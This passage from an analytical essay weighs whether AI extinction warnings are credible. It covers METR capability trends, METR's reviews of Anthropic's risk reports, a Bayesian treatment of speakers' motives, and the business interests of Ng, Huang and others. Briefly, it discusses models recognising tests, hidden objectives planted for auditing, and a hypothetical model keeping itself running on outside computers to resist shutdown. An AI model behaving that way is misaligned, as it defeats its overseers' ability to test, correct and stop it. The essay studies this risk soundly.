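At that rate, the best public models would manage tasks of about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. This strongly supports the claim that AI will surpass people at a good deal of skilled work. It also weakens LeCun's long-held view that large language models can't plan well enough to become very capable, because a model can hardly finish a day's programming without planning.

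The trend has proved more reliable than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI performance on real work seems to lag far behind METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on that trend with figures from inside two AI companies, using a stricter success rate of 80%. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

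Models also lag in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and the results fit his argument about open-ended tasks. A system with poor judgement would struggle to outwit all of humanity, however well it programs.

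The gap might close quickly if AI speeds up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that abilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

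A doubling of speed need not lead to an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. Progress runs away only if this loop keeps strengthening without more computing power. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

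### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, pointed out that the previous rating was "very low". In its report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If one did, the company thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

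Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and the company could have vetoed their review but did not remove anything.

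Ng can cite this review, since a group that takes loss of control seriously examined some of the world's most capable models and judged the danger low. It is the best available evidence against the claim that current models are about to kill people. But the reassurance depends on the models' limited capabilities, and those limits are disappearing. A more capable model might be just as safe if developers had shown that their training gives models the intended aims, but they have not, so the danger has to be assessed again for each new model.

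In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These verdicts come from the science of loss-of-control risk, which Cotra (2026) calls "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment test, they often can't tell whether training merely taught it to pass. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

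### Evidence that should change minds

Surviving the next decade would be very weak evidence that the danger is small. If Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10%, he gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving that long, and Ng is virtually certain that it will. Someone who now thinks the two are equally likely to be right should lower her confidence in Hubinger only from 50% to about 47% if humanity survives to 2036. Waiting therefore won't usefully settle the dispute, and people have to watch the separate steps.

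On capability, a fair-minded person should worry more if METR's staff adopted evaluations that models had designed, or if companies let models choose research directions and got better results. They should worry less if the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own work stayed flat for a year or two while benchmark scores kept rising, because that would suggest the benchmarks measure something narrower than the ability to run a research project or seize a power grid.

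Researchers can test whether a model's hidden aims are detectable by planting one and seeing whether others find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Continued success with far more capable models, including models that can tell when they are being tested, would be good evidence that Ng's confidence in engineering is justified, while repeated failure would be good evidence against it.

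Evidence of resistance would be most alarming if a model pursued the same hidden aim in many unrelated tasks, under clear instructions, after its developers had tried to train the aim away. If a model kept itself running on outside computers while people tried to stop it, that would show it also had some of the means to resist. Developers could reassure people if, before training their next model, they correctly predicted in writing how it would fail. AI developers mostly can't do this yet, although aircraft engineers can for their designs.

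Outsiders will be able to weigh much of this evidence only if companies publish it. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

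## Does a speaker's motive tell us whether a warning is true?

Because Anthropic redacted that evidence, readers outside the company can only partly check METR's conclusions and have to take the rest on trust, so it is natural to ask who is speaking and what they stand to gain. Ng's complaint about motives is strongest here, but readers can learn less from a speaker's motive than it might seem.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described it in their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists later confirmed the ring structure by experiment.

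A related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, rejects what someone says because of that person's job, wealth or allegiances, as in "he would say that, he sells the stuff". Anyone who argues that Amodei profits from talk of extinction, so AI won't cause it, commits this fallacy. Ng doesn't quite do so, because he has separate reasons for thinking the danger is tiny, but a listener who heard only his New Delhi remark easily might.

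### When the listener has to take someone's word

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that it is sometimes reasonable to bring up a speaker's circumstances. If a speaker offers an argument, listeners can check the steps themselves, so his finances are irrelevant. But testimony requires listeners to rely on his honesty and judgement, and money can distort both. David Hume's reasons for suspecting witnesses, published in 1748, included that they "have an interest in what they affirm".

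Courts treat motive in much the same way. A lawyer may ask a witness whether he stands to gain from the verdict, and jurors may discount his testimony if he does. But discounting testimony doesn't mean believing the opposite. If the only witness to a robbery turns out to have taken a bribe, the jurors lose their reason to think the defendant was there, but the bribe doesn't show that he was somewhere else.

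The dispute over extinction contains both arguments and testimony. Carlsmith's six-step calculation is an argument, and a critic can dispute any of its factors without knowing who paid his salary. When Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer, this was partly testimony, because readers could not see Anthropic's unreleased models. Coxon's post was nearly all testimony. His resignation supports it better than his assurance, quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), that "this is not a marketing stunt". The assurance is very weak evidence, since a marketer would write the same thing.

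### What a warning adds to the odds

Under Bayes' rule, how much a listener should learn from a warning depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. If the companies would give the warning in either case, it is no evidence about whether the danger is real, however alarming it sounds.

Let p be the probability that the listener gave to the danger beforehand. Let a be the chance that companies would warn if the danger were real, and b the chance that they would warn if it were not. After a warning, the probability should be:

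(p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Take an invented starting figure of 5%, and suppose that warnings are so profitable that companies would issue them with probability 0.9 either way:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.05

The warning changes nothing, and the figure stays at 5%. Now suppose that warnings also cost the companies something, so that they would issue them with probability 0.9 if the danger were real but only 0.3 if it were not:

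(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = about 0.136

The warning raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 13.6%. In 1,000 possible worlds with these odds, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. Companies warn in 45 of the dangerous worlds and 285 of the safe ones, so 45 of the 330 worlds with warnings are dangerous.

A commercial motive can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it does not make the danger less likely. Suppose someone trusted the companies and raised their estimate of the danger from 5% to 13.6%, then learned that the companies would have warned whether or not the danger was real. They should return to 5%, the estimate based on the other evidence, not drop to zero. This fall in the estimate may be why exposing a motive feels like refuting the claim.

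A warning would be evidence against the danger only if companies were less likely to give it when the danger was real. This is plausible, because a company that found something frightening in its own models might keep quiet for fear that the government would shut it down, while a company with harmless models could talk about doom freely. If the probability of a warning were 0.5 with a real danger and 0.9 without one, a warning would lower the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.8%. Ng has not argued for this theory, and it fits badly with the employees who told Axios in private that they were afraid.

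The rule also applies to silence. If companies warn with probability 0.9 in a dangerous world and 0.3 in a safe one, their silence should reduce a 5% estimate of danger to about 0.7%. If they warn with probability 0.9 in both, silence should leave it at 5%. So anyone who thinks the warnings are pure advertising has no reason to be reassured when a company doesn't give one.

Finding the right values for a and b is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Medical researchers can measure the effect of a motive because there are many trials of many drugs. Lundh and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. But there are only a few frontier AI companies, and nobody can observe how they would talk if AI were known to be safe.

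Warnings from people outside the companies can help answer this question, because Anthropic's profits don't make an unaffiliated professor more likely to sound the alarm. Alexander (2026) relied on this point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published a week before Ng spoke in New Delhi. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Alexander concluded that theories about a corporate motive are "clearly false". That is too strong, because executives can emphasise a widespread fear when it suits them. Academics also read one another's work, so the 1,580 answers are not all independent evidence.

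### What Ng stands to gain or lose

The same test applies to reassurance. If a speaker would call the danger nonsense whether or not it was real, the listener should still think it 5% likely after hearing him.

Ng has several businesses that depend on enthusiasm for AI. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists them because he sits on its board. He runs AI Fund and DeepLearning.AI, and he chairs Coursera, which is publicly traded, and LandingAI, which sells software for interpreting images. Since July 2025 he has been managing partner of AI Aspire, which advises on AI strategy. The start-ups that AI Fund backs benefit from free models, and all these businesses would probably suffer if customers and students came to see AI as a threat.

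Ng's views on regulation only partly fit these interests. AI Fund probably has stakes in many of the applications he wants governments to regulate, although start-ups rarely have enough users to face the heaviest duties he proposes.

Ng's seat on Amazon's board, which he has held since April 2024, further complicates the question of motive. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a group of investors urged shareholders to vote against him and three other directors, whom they accused of improperly keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot. Shareholders elected every nominee that May, according to preliminary results in Barchart. Directors normally serve until the next annual meeting, so his term should run until 2027.

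Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic, the company whose warnings Ng distrusts. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* put the value of Amazon's $8 billion investment at more than $70 billion in the spring of 2026. Amazon recorded a first-quarter gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, more than half of its pre-tax profit, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic projected in its share offering filing that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company afterwards, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At that percentage, a $100 billion rise in Anthropic's value would add $14.7 billion to Amazon's stake on paper.

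Ng's seat on Amazon's board gives him an interest that runs against his accusation. If extinction warnings make Anthropic look more valuable, as he claims, they also enrich Amazon's shareholders, whose interests he is supposed to protect. People usually give more credit to a statement that could hurt the speaker, so a listener who counts AI Fund against Ng should count the Amazon seat in his favour. It shouldn't count for much, because his own share of any gain is presumably small, and because Amazon also offers its cloud customers more than 50 models, some of them open-weight, and would lose business if governments restricted open-weight models.

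### Huang's accusations

Jensen Huang has a simpler interest, because Nvidia makes the chips that run most advanced AI. Axios pointed out that he can sell more of them if AI keeps growing and governments restrict it less. Nvidia also invests in its customers, and Huang joked to investors that when his company puts in one, "a hundred comes back in".

He made that joke at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned. At the same event he said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" This is Ng's argument applied to a different product. It has some basis, since a company can profit from selling protection against the abilities it advertises. But Epoch AI reviewed Claude Mythos Preview and found that its ability to exploit software flaws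 was real, so there was a problem whether or not anyone profited from it.

Later that month Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hong quoted him explaining the warnings by saying that such claims from such people made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". This reverses the genetic fallacy, because Huang starts from the belief that the warning is false and infers a hidden motive. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to make the mistake. The explanation may be correct, but it can't support the assumption that he is wrong. Huang also overlooks the possibility that people like Amodei are honestly mistaken, or that he himself is.

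In the same interview, Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification instead of scaring people. He wanted them to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei could agree with that, but the two disagree about how fast companies should go and whether governments should have any say beyond existing laws.

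On 23 September Huang made a better argument. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when the podcast host Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He was right that neither a speaker's distinction nor a speaker's greed settles whether a claim is true, and Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates are a "wild guess". But Huang's 0% is also an estimate, and no chipmaker has the evidence to support a figure that low.

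He also told Klein that alarmists had a "horrible" track record. A record of false alarms is much better evidence than a motive, because it helps show how often such speakers are right. The record is mixed. GPT-2 did not cause the damage that OpenAI feared, but the worried experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament came closer than the calmer superforecasters in predicting when AI would master the Mathematical Olympiad. Huang's other complaint was that frightening forecasts could put young people off going to college. If so, people who give warnings should choose their words carefully, but the harm doesn't affect whether the forecasts are true.

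On 22 October, the day Ng spoke in New Delhi, Huang told a conference in Berlin that the extinction warnings were "made up" and "cheap" attempts to win headlines. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026) noted that Nvidia had pledged nearly $10 billion of investment in European technology during the same tour and urged the continent to move faster. Calling the warnings "made up" goes further than his position in September, when he said he did not know the executives' motives. The published account includes no new evidence from him for the change.

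Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. That seems fair, and the most plausible view of Amodei is similar. Suppose Huang would dismiss a false danger with probability 0.9 and a real one with probability 0.6, because some real dangers would alarm him even though he sells chips. If a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, Huang's dismissal should lower that estimate to about 3.4%. If he would dismiss both kinds of danger with probability 0.9, his dismissal should leave the estimate at 5%.

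Huang's hostility to the warnings is also a small piece of evidence about Ng's claim. If talk of extinction brought more investment into AI, much of the money would go on chips, so Nvidia would have reason to welcome it. Huang may simply be saying what he thinks. But if he is following his commercial interest, he must expect the warnings to make his industry lose more from restrictions than it gains in investment. The frontier companies could still gain at everyone else's expense.

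### Other sceptics

Some other people who dismiss the warnings also have AI to sell. In Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former head of the Indian technology company Infosys, said of the people in the frontier companies, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is." He founded Vianai, which sells AI software to businesses. LeCun has left Meta and started a company that takes a different approach from large language models, so he gains if investors think today's leading models are a dead end.

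Developers of open-weight models have also raised large sums, despite giving their main product away. In October The Express Tribune carried a report that DeepSeek was completing a $15 billion fundraising. Its backers have the same reason as Andreessen Horowitz to oppose restrictions on such models, but their opposition may be sincere. An investor who thought open models could kill everyone would probably have invested elsewhere, so these companies' investors are likely to be people who already found the danger unconvincing.

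Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, shows that scepticism doesn't require a stake in the industry's success. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argued that stories about rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors, and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. He attributes the same motive to the warnings as Ng does, though their politics are nearly opposite. Marx has a podcast and writes for paying subscribers, so he has an interest in attention, as most critics do, and ignoring everyone with an interest would rule out almost everyone.

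### Cigarettes and missiles

Tobacco companies had an obvious reason to deny a real danger. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 American cigarette makers paid for a statement in more than 400 newspapers, which said there was no proof that smoking was a cause of the disease. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

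A sceptical reader in 1954 could have worked out that cigarette makers would deny the link between smoking and cancer whether or not it existed. That was a reason to ignore their denial, but he still needed Doll and Hill's research to learn that cigarettes cause cancer. The case should worry anyone who treats Huang's confidence as evidence, although there is no sign that Huang has private research contradicting what he says.

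A later episode is closer to Ng's charge. By 2009 Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, had admitted that smoking causes cancer and supported a law giving the federal government power to regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising and new products would help protect the leading brand. They had a point about the commercial advantage, but cigarettes were still lethal. A company can seek a rule for its own benefit even when the danger is real.

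The "missile gap" is an example of an industry gaining from an exaggerated danger. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a vice-president of Convair, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was badly underestimating how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. Convair built the American Atlas missile, so it stood to win orders if the government believed him. Symington took the claim to President Eisenhower, and politicians campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

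Lanphier's job was a good reason to distrust his numbers, but it took satellites to show they were wrong. He may well have believed them, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about his missiles at the time. Thirteen months after the correction, the United States and the Soviet Union still came close to nuclear war over Cuba. If frontier companies are exaggerating how soon or how likely a catastrophe is, the true risk could be much smaller than they suggest and still deserve serious attention.

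The cigarette makers denied that their own product was dangerous, and Convair exaggerated the danger of someone else's. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, warn about a product they are building, and their warnings could attract customers or get the product banned. It is therefore harder to tell in advance whether the warnings serve the companies' interests, and how much to discount what they say.

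### Newslaundry's fourth camp

Samrat X and Sharma, writing for the Indian news site Newslaundry, divided opinion into people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think the executives are trying to fool everyone, and people who don't know. They then proposed a fourth camp for people who suspect that the first two are both right. They wrote that the two beliefs are "not mutually exclusive", which is consistent with Bayes' rule. In the example where companies would warn regardless, the warning was not evidence either way, so the probability of danger stayed at 5%.

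If the danger is real, the executives are telling the truth about its existence, but they could still mislead the public about how soon it will arrive, how well their own company is handling it, or which law would reduce it. Philip Morris, for example, told the truth about cancer but had its own reasons for preferring one law to another.

The fourth camp also has to be careful about its evidence. Samrat X and Sharma cited a broad consensus among academic researchers and industry leaders that AI systems may escape human control, after quoting Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis. Someone who suspects those four of fooling the public can't also treat their agreement as a reason for fear. They would have to rely on the academics, including Hinton, who admits he is guessing.

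People who distrust the AI companies also have a practical problem, because those companies hold much of the evidence needed to judge the danger. Since they can't take the companies' word for it or infer safety from the companies' motives, they would have to rely on investigators who can examine unreleased models and publish their findings without the developer's permission.
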